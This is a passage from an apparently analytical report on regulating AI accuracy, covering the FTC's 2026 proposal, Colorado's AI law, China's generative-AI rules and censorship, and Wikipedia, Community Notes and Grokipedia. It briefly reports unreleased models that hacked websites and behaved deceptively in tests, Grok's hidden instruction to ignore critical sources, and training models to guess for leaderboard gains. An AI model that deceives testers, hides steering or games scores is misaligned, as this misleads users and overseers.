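The proposal regulates what companies claim about their models, and a model's output matters mainly as evidence. Despite its title, the proposal would therefore not cover most of the false answers in the earlier cases. Three invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, a museum's wrong opening date and a wrong voting deadline are ordinary errors, as is a false accusation of fraud unless the company intended it.

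The FTC has already acted on claims of this kind, against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, and the FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% on general-purpose text. The commission brought that case by comparing the advertised figure with a test result, and did not have to rule on any contested question of fact. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, stresses that the earlier cases concerned deceptive marketing claims, and that the commission must show a material misrepresentation each time.

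Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The criticism is fair, but hidden steering does happen, and xAI's chatbot Grok is a much better example than the commission's imaginary developer. In February 2025, users discovered a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. While it was in place, anyone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation would have received an answer shaped by a rule they knew nothing about, from a company that advertised the chatbot as truth-seeking.

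The commission has a case. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, calls its concern genuine in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed finds several parts of the proposal consistent with established law but thinks others depart from it significantly. FDD, a national security think tank, points out in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people rely on AI systems for financial, legal and medical help. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, opposes the proposal but agrees that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the law can hold the companies to those claims.

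The attorneys general also point out a weakness in the exemption for hallucinations. As the technology improves, they argue, errors that were once unavoidable may come to result from developers' design choices. This has already begun, as the differences between models on AA-Omniscience show. A provider that trains its model to guess because guessing raises leaderboard scores has put an undisclosed goal ahead of accuracy. By the commission's reasoning, that could count as deceptive steering. Training models to guess would also affect many more answers than ideology does, but the proposal doesn't address it.

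### Accurate compared with what?

The commission needs some idea of what a model would have answered without steering before it can say that steering "suppressed" accuracy. The attorneys general deny that there was ever a neutral answer. Developers choose the training text, train the model further on people's ratings and revise it after release, and each step changes its output. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the proposal misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

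This is right about the technology. A model that has only been pretrained tends to repeat whatever its training text repeats most, and teaching it to say "I don't know" is itself a kind of steering. But people can still identify a distortion without a neutral starting point. Newspapers don't have one either, and readers can catch them printing a false date. For an established fact, the commission could compare the model's answer with the record, regardless of what the model would have said before its developers adjusted it.

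The objection is much stronger for the decisions that Colorado's law covers, such as hiring, lending and housing. Suppose 100 people over 50 apply for jobs that 50 of them could do well, and past managers would have hired only ten. A model trained to copy the managers rejects 90 applicants, including at least 40 capable ones. If the developer adjusts the model to select more of them, it predicts the managers' decisions less accurately but may predict ability more accurately, so whether the adjustment has suppressed accuracy depends on which of these the model was supposed to predict.

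A recommendation to hire someone is not an established fact of the kind found in a civil register or encyclopedia, so a rule about "truthful outputs" fits it badly. The commission could reasonably object if a vendor sold a model as a pure predictor of sales figures and secretly adjusted it for something else, since that would again be a false claim about the product. But the attorneys general can fairly reply that an employer already expects hiring software to comply with discrimination law.

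### The attempt to displace Colorado's law

Colorado passed its original AI Act in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about seven weeks before the FTC's proposal. According to Tech Policy Press, the revision made existing civil-rights laws the standard for judging bias. The FTC thinks the new version has the same fault as the old one, because a developer could still be liable if a customer's use of its product results in discrimination, and might alter the model's output to reduce that risk.

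The FTC concedes that its founding Act does not expressly override state law. It relies instead on implied preemption, under which a federal law displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide whether federal law displaces state law, so the FTC cannot do so through a policy statement.

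The commission's exception for disclosure makes its argument harder to sustain. A developer could adjust its hiring model to satisfy Colorado, tell every customer prominently that it had done so, and comply with both laws. The two laws would directly conflict only if Colorado prohibited the disclosure. Otherwise, the commission would have to argue that the state law obstructs federal policy, perhaps because it pushes developers into changes that are hard to explain fully to users. Arnold & Porter mention this argument, but they doubt that anyone yet knows what would count as adequate disclosure. A notice that the output complies with discrimination law may or may not be enough.

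The dispute is largely theoretical for now. Colorado's revised rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*). In a lawsuit challenging the law, the state's attorney general has agreed not to enforce either version until the state has written detailed regulations and the court has ruled on a request to suspend the law (McDermott, *Colorado narrows its AI law*).

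### Free speech and the arbiter of truth

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The group also signed a joint comment (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). Strictly speaking, the proposal does not do this, since the FTC would judge whether a company had hidden its aims. To judge the Grok example, the commission would need only the hidden instruction and the advertising.

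But hidden instructions are seldom exposed so clearly. More often the commission would have to infer the aim from the answers, by arguing that the errors lean too far in one direction to be accidental. That would require it to decide what the right answers were. For "historical injustices", the commission's own example, its staff would be ruling on how a model should describe slavery or colonial rule.

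The commission is poorly placed to do that impartially. Congress designed it for five members, with no more than three from one party, but Trump removed its two Democrats in 2025 and only two commissioners voted on the proposal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the President's task force on the subject and has said the final policy should advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Evans and colleagues feared that a political faction might one day take over a body that judges truth, and the commission would begin that role already controlled by one party.

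The First Amendment limits what the FTC could do in any case. The government may punish misleading advertising, but it generally may not punish speech for its viewpoint. Fentonmiller cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full constitutional protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about how social networks select what their users see. On this view, a developer that decides how its model should discuss abortion is making an editorial choice, as a magazine does. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) presented its comment as advice on how the First Amendment constrains AI regulation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, partly because it would work against the administration's own policy of encouraging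 innovation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation raises the same objection as these groups, which makes it hard to dismiss as partisan.

The ACLU (2026) takes the more measured view that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. Writing an essay, for example, differs from rejecting a loan application. The FTC would probably reply that it wants to regulate companies' marketing claims, not the essays their models write. That reply works if a company has made a specific promise, such as "we never adjust answers for political reasons". It is much weaker if the commission has only inferred a promise from people's use of chatbots to get information. If offering to answer questions implies a promise of objectivity, nearly every editorial choice could breach it, and companies would have to attach government-approved warnings to their own opinions.

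### The unfinished statement and the autumn subpoenas

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal in the Federal Register at the end of August, and no final version has been reported since. Finalizing it would not change the law. The law firm BCLP explains in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and prove it, and it can already sue over a hidden instruction under Section 5.

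In October 2026 the FTC did start using its powers against AI companies, but over safety incidents. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that it had sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI, after unreleased models hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

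The investigation and the proposal share a legal basis, and the subpoenas ask for marketing material, where the commission would look for promises of accuracy. Nothing reported so far suggests that it is looking for them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes a more relevant demand from 2023, when the FTC asked OpenAI for its public statements about the accuracy of its products and its research on what consumers understood about them. That research would be valuable evidence because the 2026 proposal depends on what reasonable users expect from a chatbot, which a survey could measure more accurately than two commissioners could estimate.

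### China's measures on generative AI

China has gone much further. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures make a provider responsible as a content producer for what its model generates, which resembles the Munich court's conclusion about Google's overviews.

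The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no provider could have achieved. The milder final text requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. They must also try to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Taken alone, these clauses are close to what Wachter and colleagues want from European law.

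But the same article that calls for accuracy also requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image, undermines national unity and social stability, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also forbids false and harmful information, but most of the other prohibitions apply whether or not a statement is true. An accurate account of a massacre, for example, could be forbidden because it harms the country's image.

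A Chinese court has explained how the two kinds of duty differ. A man asked a chatbot about a university and got false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. He sued the provider, and the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against him in a decision reported in January 2026. It held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company. It also held that providers have a strict duty to keep out illegal and harmful content, but that for ordinary inaccuracies they need only take reasonable measures, such as warning users and applying the usual techniques for improving reliability.

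China also has the numerical pass marks that the American rules lack. A technical standard issued in February 2024 tells providers how to test a model before they register it with the authorities, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 kinds of risk and sets these tests:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General output | At least 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable |
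| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it shows none of the listed risks. Inaccuracy counts as a risk only for services with special safety needs, such as medical information, and the standard describes it as a serious departure from scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. The last test exists because a model could pass the others by refusing every question. It must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider has to train its model to discuss approved subjects fluently and refuse the others, rather than avoid politics altogether.

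### How Chinese models answer political questions

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the effect in a 2026 PNAS Nexus study that put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and made more errors. DeepSeek's error rate was 22%, while no American model's rate was much above 10%.

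Those models are now old, but more recent tests gave similar results. In the August 2026 audit by Lin and Blachez, Chinese chatbots failed more than twice as often as Western ones, mostly by declining to answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. The agency works for a rival government, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Pan and Xu used different questions and reached a compatible result.

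It is harder to show that the 2023 measures caused the difference. Chinese websites were heavily censored long before anyone trained a language model on them, and Waight and colleagues found state-written news throughout the Chinese text that developers around the world use. A model trained on that text would lean towards the government's views even if no regulator reviewed the model. Pan and Xu tried to separate the explanations by asking the questions in both Chinese and English. The language made less difference than whether the model came from China, which suggests that developers' decisions matter as well as the training text.

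One of the errors shows how the two causes can combine. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, a Chinese model replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Censors may have removed mentions of Liu from the model's training text, leaving it to guess, as models do about unfamiliar birthdays. This is a simpler explanation than deliberate training to mislead, though that is also possible. If the removal did lead to the error, a rule that requires providers to remove harmful content has caused the kind of false statement it also requires them to prevent.

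The refusals also make the tests of knowledge described earlier less reliable. On AA-Omniscience, a model that could describe what happened in Beijing in June 1989 but refuses to do so scores zero, the same as a model that declines because it lacks the information. Both score higher than a model that answers with a detail wrong. A censored model would therefore look cautious on a test with many such questions. Testers can partly guard against this by comparing refusal rates across subjects. If a model answers nine in ten questions about French politics but only six in ten of similar difficulty about Chinese politics, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap.

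### When a true answer can break the rule

It is an established fact that the Chinese army shot civilians in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989, but the number of deaths is disputed. Chinese officials acknowledged about 300, including soldiers, and other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand. An accuracy rule would require a model to say that the shootings happened, give the range of estimates and explain why nobody knows the exact figure. The American truth-seeking principle would require roughly that answer, while the Chinese measures forbid it in practice.

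A good way to distinguish accuracy checks from content control is therefore to ask whether a provider can defend an answer by proving it true.

| Rule | Can a true answer break it? | Does telling users put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rule, truth-seeking | No, unless it hides real uncertainty | No |
| US purchasing rule, neutrality | Yes, if the developer built in an ideological slant | Yes |
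| FTC proposal | Yes, if a hidden aim shaped the answer | Yes |
| China's list of forbidden content | Yes | No |

The American rules on steering only partly pass this test, because a model could break them with a one-sided selection of true facts. But a company can keep the slant if it discloses it, so users can still get the information and know that it is slanted. In China, a banned answer remains unlawful even if the provider labels it.

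Proving that an answer is true only helps if someone other than the enforcer keeps the record. The Medicaid limit is a good subject for a government test because the states publish it, and an agency that disliked the figure could not change it by objecting to a chatbot's answer. Liu Xiaobo's biography would be a poor subject for a test run by the Chinese state, which imprisoned him and controls the archives. American officials can also be tempted to favor their own politics. In an AI plan published the day Trump signed the order on truth-seeking, the White House told the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The human causes of global warming are about as well established as any fact in science. An official who left the subject out of a truthfulness test would be protecting a political position, even if every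 answer on the test were marked correctly.

The choice of questions therefore needs as much protection as the answers. A US agency could already provide this within M-26-04. It could draw questions at random from the records its staff use, publish them after each round, and count refusals and errors separately for each subject. It could leave disputes about a record to the office that keeps it. Any question a model failed would then be something like Oklahoma's Medicaid limit, for which the vendor, the agency and the public could all look up the right figure.

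## Wikipedia, Community Notes and Grokipedia

States publish their own Medicaid limits, but no office keeps an official record of most facts about history, culture or recent news. People look these facts up in records that volunteers, companies or journalists maintain, and language models use many of the same records in training and live search. Wikipedia is the best known of these records. Others include Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles a language model writes, and the verdicts that professional fact-checkers publish on single claims. Anyone who wants to hold a model to one of these records needs to know who can change it and who decides what stays.

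### How Wikipedia settles a disputed sentence

Wikipedia has about 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, and almost anyone can edit most of them. The English edition's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check everything in an article against a reliable published source. Wikipedia's editors do not try to establish the truth directly, and an earlier version of the policy described the standard as "verifiability, not truth". Reliable sources are those with a reputation for checking facts, such as academic journals, textbooks and good newspapers. Personal blogs and forum posts mostly do not count, and neither does Wikipedia itself.

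The Wikipedia article that misled Google's AI Overview gave both 1986 and 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. If an editor deletes 1987, anyone who wants to restore it must cite a source that directly supports that year, and a travel blog does not qualify. Someone who attended the opening in 1986 cannot rely on memory, but can cite the *Daily Gleaner*'s report from the following day, even if the only copy is on paper in a library.

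Anyone who then removes the *Gleaner* citation has to give a specific reason, for example that the cited article does not contain the date. Editors discuss the disagreement on a public page until they reach a consensus, and they can take doubts about a source to a noticeboard. They also keep a list of ratings for the most disputed sources. If good sources disagree, the Wikipedia article should give both dates and attribute each one.

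An editor who finds a sentence without a source can mark it "citation needed" and leave it for others to fix. But editors are supposed to delete poorly sourced, damaging claims about living people immediately. If the murders that ChatGPT falsely attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen had appeared in an article, they should not have lasted long.

A related policy bans original research. For example, Marley died on 11 May 1981 and the museum opened on 11 May 1986. An editor can report both dates, but cannot write that the founders chose the anniversary deliberately unless that conclusion appears in a published source.

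These rules leave it to publishers to decide what is true. If every newspaper repeats a mistake, Wikipedia will repeat it too, and an expert who knows better has to publish the correction somewhere else first. The advantage is that editors who disagree about a subject can still agree on what a source contains. Readers can also check an article's history to see who changed a sentence and when.

### The ban on AI-written articles

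On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteers banned the use of language models to write articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous rule covered only new articles generated from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors.

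Wikipedia's guideline on large language models prohibits editors from using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. The guideline urges caution even with light editing, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it.

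The ban is hard to enforce because some people write like language models. The guideline therefore requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone is punished, and recommends checking whether the text complies with the main content policies. A well-sourced paragraph from a chatbot may go unnoticed. But a model can produce an article in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to check its citations. Letting editors reject such text outright saves them a lot of work. The ban also makes Wikipedia more useful for checking models, because an encyclopedia full of their output would repeat their mistakes.

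### Fewer readers and more crawlers

Wikipedia needs visitors because some of them become editors or donors. Human page views between March and August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. AI summaries probably explain only part of this drop. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that found AI Overviews had reduced referrals from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%. The effect on total views would be smaller, because people also reach the site in other ways. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

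Meanwhile, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reports in *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* that bandwidth use has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain the difference in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. The foundation stores copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, where serving them takes fewer resources. Crawlers also request obscure pages, so more of their requests have to go to the main data centres.

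The foundation now slows down some scrapers and charges large companies for access, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). It has signed deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* compares these deals to the enclosure of common land. The comparison seems too strong as long as anyone can still copy the articles for free, because the companies are paying for fast, reliable access, not permission. The payments could give AI companies some influence over the foundation, but volunteers, not foundation staff, decide what the articles contain.

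### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter, now X, started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that are rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, because in a simple vote the larger political side could get any note it liked approved.

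The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The global mean, μ, reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term, i_u, reflects how much more or less generous this rater is than average. The last two numbers are viewpoint scores for the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. X shows the note to everyone if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. All other notes "need more ratings", and only contributors see them.

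The software fits all the terms together, without labels for who is on the left or right. It chooses values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on viewpoint scores (0.15 against 0.03), so the software uses viewpoint to account for as much of the ratings as it can before using the note term.

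For a small example, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint score of either +1 or −1. Three notes with ten ratings each then get these results under the 2022 penalties:

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Note's viewpoint score | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.52 | Yes |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | No |
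| C | 10 of 10 | No ratings | 0.65 | 0.13 | No |

Notes A and B both have 80% helpful ratings, but only A has support from both sides. For B, the formula predicts ratings of 0.96 (0.2 + 0.25 + 0.51) from the +1 side and −0.06 (0.2 + 0.25 − 0.51) from the other side, close to the actual 1 and 0. Viewpoint explains most of B's support, so B's note term is low. Note C has the lowest note term despite unanimous approval, because there is no evidence that anyone on the other side would agree.

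*Needs More Ratings* (2026) describes the current version, which covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters and recalculates the scores every hour. The penalty now works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings equal to the global mean. Note A's ten ratings add up to 8, which is 6 more than the global mean would predict, so its note term would be 6 / (10 + 9) = 0.32, below the 0.40 needed for X to show it. With twenty ratings in the same proportions, it would be 12 / (20 + 9) = 0.41, and X would show it. The penalty makes it harder for a note to pass by chance, but it also delays good notes. About 530,000 notes met all the core model's other conditions but were still below 0.40.

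The system also needs a rule for whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, raters lost their influence if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched a note's eventual label. Along with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. These tests exclude careless and malicious people, but also anyone who is often right when most others are wrong.

X also simplifies by using a single viewpoint score, which it keeps "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). The score can represent only one main division. If two groups disagree about vaccines but vote the same way on most other notes, the software may place them on the same side and fail to recognize when a vaccine note has won agreement between opponents.

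### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate and to reduce sharing of the posts they appear on. A 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, and another study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. X's own team cites both in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In an experiment on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. Their surveys suggest that notes also change beliefs, since people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim.

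But the formula measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a false note could pass if both sides believe it, and a true correction will fail if one side refuses to accept it. In the example above, a note with five helpful ratings from one side and five unhelpful ratings from the other would have a note term of 0.26, however good its sources were.

This is a serious weakness during elections, when many false claims please one side. NewsGuard examined false posts about the November 2026 midterms and found that 93.1% had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 had been corrected, including several shared by X's owner, Elon Musk. NewsGuard chose the claims, so the figure is not the failure rate for all misleading posts, but corrections would have been especially useful on the posts it covers.

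Notes are also slow. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that human-written notes that reached "helpful" status took a median of 5.9 hours to do so. A popular post can get most of its views in that time.

### Letting AI write the notes

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run programs that propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested that both people and models write notes, but only people rate them. A new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A classifier also checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions.

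After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by the same formula, so a program has to do much better than the average person to write notes on a large scale.

X's own program, the Community Writer, is by far the most active. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, though its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. It uses two versions of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. The models research a post and draft a note, other models reject weak drafts, and software deletes notes whose first few ratings are poor. When the program and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the program's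 note came first 60% of the time.

The number of helpful notes per day grew by 86% in the year after AI began writing notes. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note from a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but some of those people would presumably have written a note without the AI one, so not all of the AI notes add to the total.

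*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, an independent field test, found more mixed results. About 13% of its AI notes were rated "helpful", compared with 18% of human notes, but only 1.1% were rated "unhelpful", compared with 4.1%. The AI notes started later and got fewer ratings, which lowers scores, so the comparison somewhat favors the human notes. The AI writer still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers. A minority of skilled people must therefore write a large share of the successful human notes.

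None of these figures measures whether AI notes are true. X trained one of its two writing models on notes that people had found helpful, which rewards the model for convincing raters. Evans and colleagues warned about selecting AI statements for something other than truth, and this is a mild case of that. The program must find sources, which people can check. But experts should still check a random sample of the AI notes that X has shown, as they did for the vaccine notes.

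X's control over Community Notes is also a concern. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. X therefore controls both the formula and the most productive writers, on a network whose owner posts many of the disputed claims. The main protection is that human contributors still rate the notes and X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the results.

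### How Grokipedia writes and corrects itself

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. Musk had called Wikipedia too liberal, and said xAI's programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia had 885,000 articles at launch and more than 6 million by August 2026, according to The Verge's *Elon Musk’s attempt at an AI Wikipedia hasn’t been updated in months*.

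*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia's early text with Wikipedia's and found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it collected were adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence. On average, these were 90% similar to the originals. Grokipedia's articles were longer and cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of the sources were reliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. The reliability ratings came partly from Wikipedia's editors, who avoid sources they have rated badly, so the comparison favours Wikipedia. The objection to citing Stormfront does not depend on those ratings.

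Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies on academic sources more than Wikipedia does. *What did Elon change?* found that it does, while *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that it relies on them less in every subject area. The second study averaged the share of each type of source across articles. A few long articles with hundreds of academic citations can raise a total without changing that average much, so the counting method and the choice of articles may each explain some of the difference.

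Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked his own biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia for *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article, or more than five per thousand words, and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. The Grokipedia article was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Another Grokipedia article had merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok's ability to find obscure details, and he criticises his Wikipedia entry for dwelling on trivial events and including no criticism of his work.

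Readers could not change Grokipedia at first. Since November 2025 they have been able to highlight a passage and suggest a change, with sources, for Grok to accept or reject. ThePrint reports that Grok used to settle most suggestions within minutes. Around 24 April 2026, Grok stopped reviewing them. DiResta and Robertson (2026) discovered this more than three months later, as they report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They tested the system with an undisputed fact, that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested the same addition, and all the requests were still "in review".

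By then 13,002 suggestions were waiting, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*. Two automated accounts had made 57.8% of all the edit requests in the data, and they had stopped even earlier. Updates resumed in late September. One fault or decision at xAI had frozen every article. Wikipedia can also fall behind, but it has thousands of editors who can act separately.

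Mistakes in Grokipedia matter more if other systems use it. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia several times when Guardian journalists asked it a small set of questions. The test was too small to show how often this happens. In a conversation for Lawfare, DiResta asked whether Grokipedia was entering training data. A chatbot that finds the same date in Wikipedia and Grokipedia may also treat the match as confirmation, even though Grokipedia may have copied the date from Wikipedia.

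### Professional fact-checkers lose their largest customer

Professional fact-checkers investigate one claim at a time and publish a verdict with their evidence. Many follow the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. The network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) explains that members must disclose their methods, funding, ownership and corrections policy, and must document their sources so that others can repeat the check. The code's role in a newsroom is roughly that of the verifiability policy on Wikipedia.

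Fact-checkers can also publish a verdict in ClaimReview, a format that software can read. Each entry is a block of code in a web page that lists the claim, the person who made it, the organisation that checked it and the rating. For the rumour about Truth Social in Ukraine, the code might contain "Zelenskyy banned Truth Social" and "False". A chatbot could look for a matching entry before answering. It would still have to read the article, because organisations use different rating scales, and a verdict of "False" on one wording may not apply to a slightly different one.

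Both kinds of work relied on large technology companies, which withdrew much of their support in 2025. Google stopped showing ClaimReview verdicts in its search results, a decision that the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) criticises in *The Great Retreat* (2026). The labels still work, but publishers have less reason to add them if searchers never see the verdicts.

Meta's withdrawal cost fact-checkers more money. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American programme, which had paid fact-checkers to review posts, and it later introduced its own version of Community Notes. Nearly 160 projects worldwide had taken part in Meta's programme, about a third of all active ones, according to Duke Reporters’ Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Participants who answered a survey got an average of about 45% of their income from the programme. Meta initially kept paying fact-checkers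 outside the United States, so only part of this income was lost immediately.

Most projects have survived. More than 30 closed in 2025 and only 10 opened, but 437 were still active in June 2026, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters’ Lab 2026 census* (2026). In the network's survey, *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), 62% of organisations had gained readers, yet 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Grants had become their largest source of income.

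Community Notes, Meta's replacement for professional fact-checking, does a somewhat different job. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed the program after the midterms and concluded that amateurs behave differently from professionals. Volunteers also depend on professionals' work. Research reviewed by Miller and colleagues found that notes on common falsehoods often build on published fact-checks. If fewer professionals investigate such claims, both human and AI note writers will have less to cite.

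### Who controls each record

| Record | Who may change it | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteers, by discussing sources | Donors, and companies that buy fast access |
| Community Notes | Contributors and approved AI writers | Raters with different viewpoints, through X's formula | X, with unpaid raters |
| Grokipedia | Readers may suggest changes | Grok | xAI |
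| Professional fact-checks | The organisation's staff | Its editors | Mainly grants and technology companies |

Wikipedia comes closest to a general record of established facts. Its checking procedure is public, anyone can challenge the result, and no funder decides what an article contains. Community Notes is better suited to individual posts. A visible note is good evidence that people with different politics found a correction useful, but a missing note is almost no evidence that a post is true. Fact-checkers investigate more thoroughly than either, but they can cover only a few claims. Grokipedia is the weakest of the four as a standard for other models, because one company's model both writes the articles and judges complaints about them.

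The differences would matter to Anna Lind, the invented politician with the wrong birthday. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules would keep her from editing her own biography, but she could ask another editor to do it. The birth certificate in her desk would not count as a source, because nobody has published it. But she could put the date on her own website, which the policy would accept for uncontroversial facts about herself.

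Community Notes could help only if a post gave the wrong date, and even then few people on either side of politics would bother to rate the note. A fact-checker would probably think the error too minor to investigate. On Grokipedia, Lind could submit the correction herself and might see it accepted within minutes, but between late April and late September 2026 she would have received no answer.
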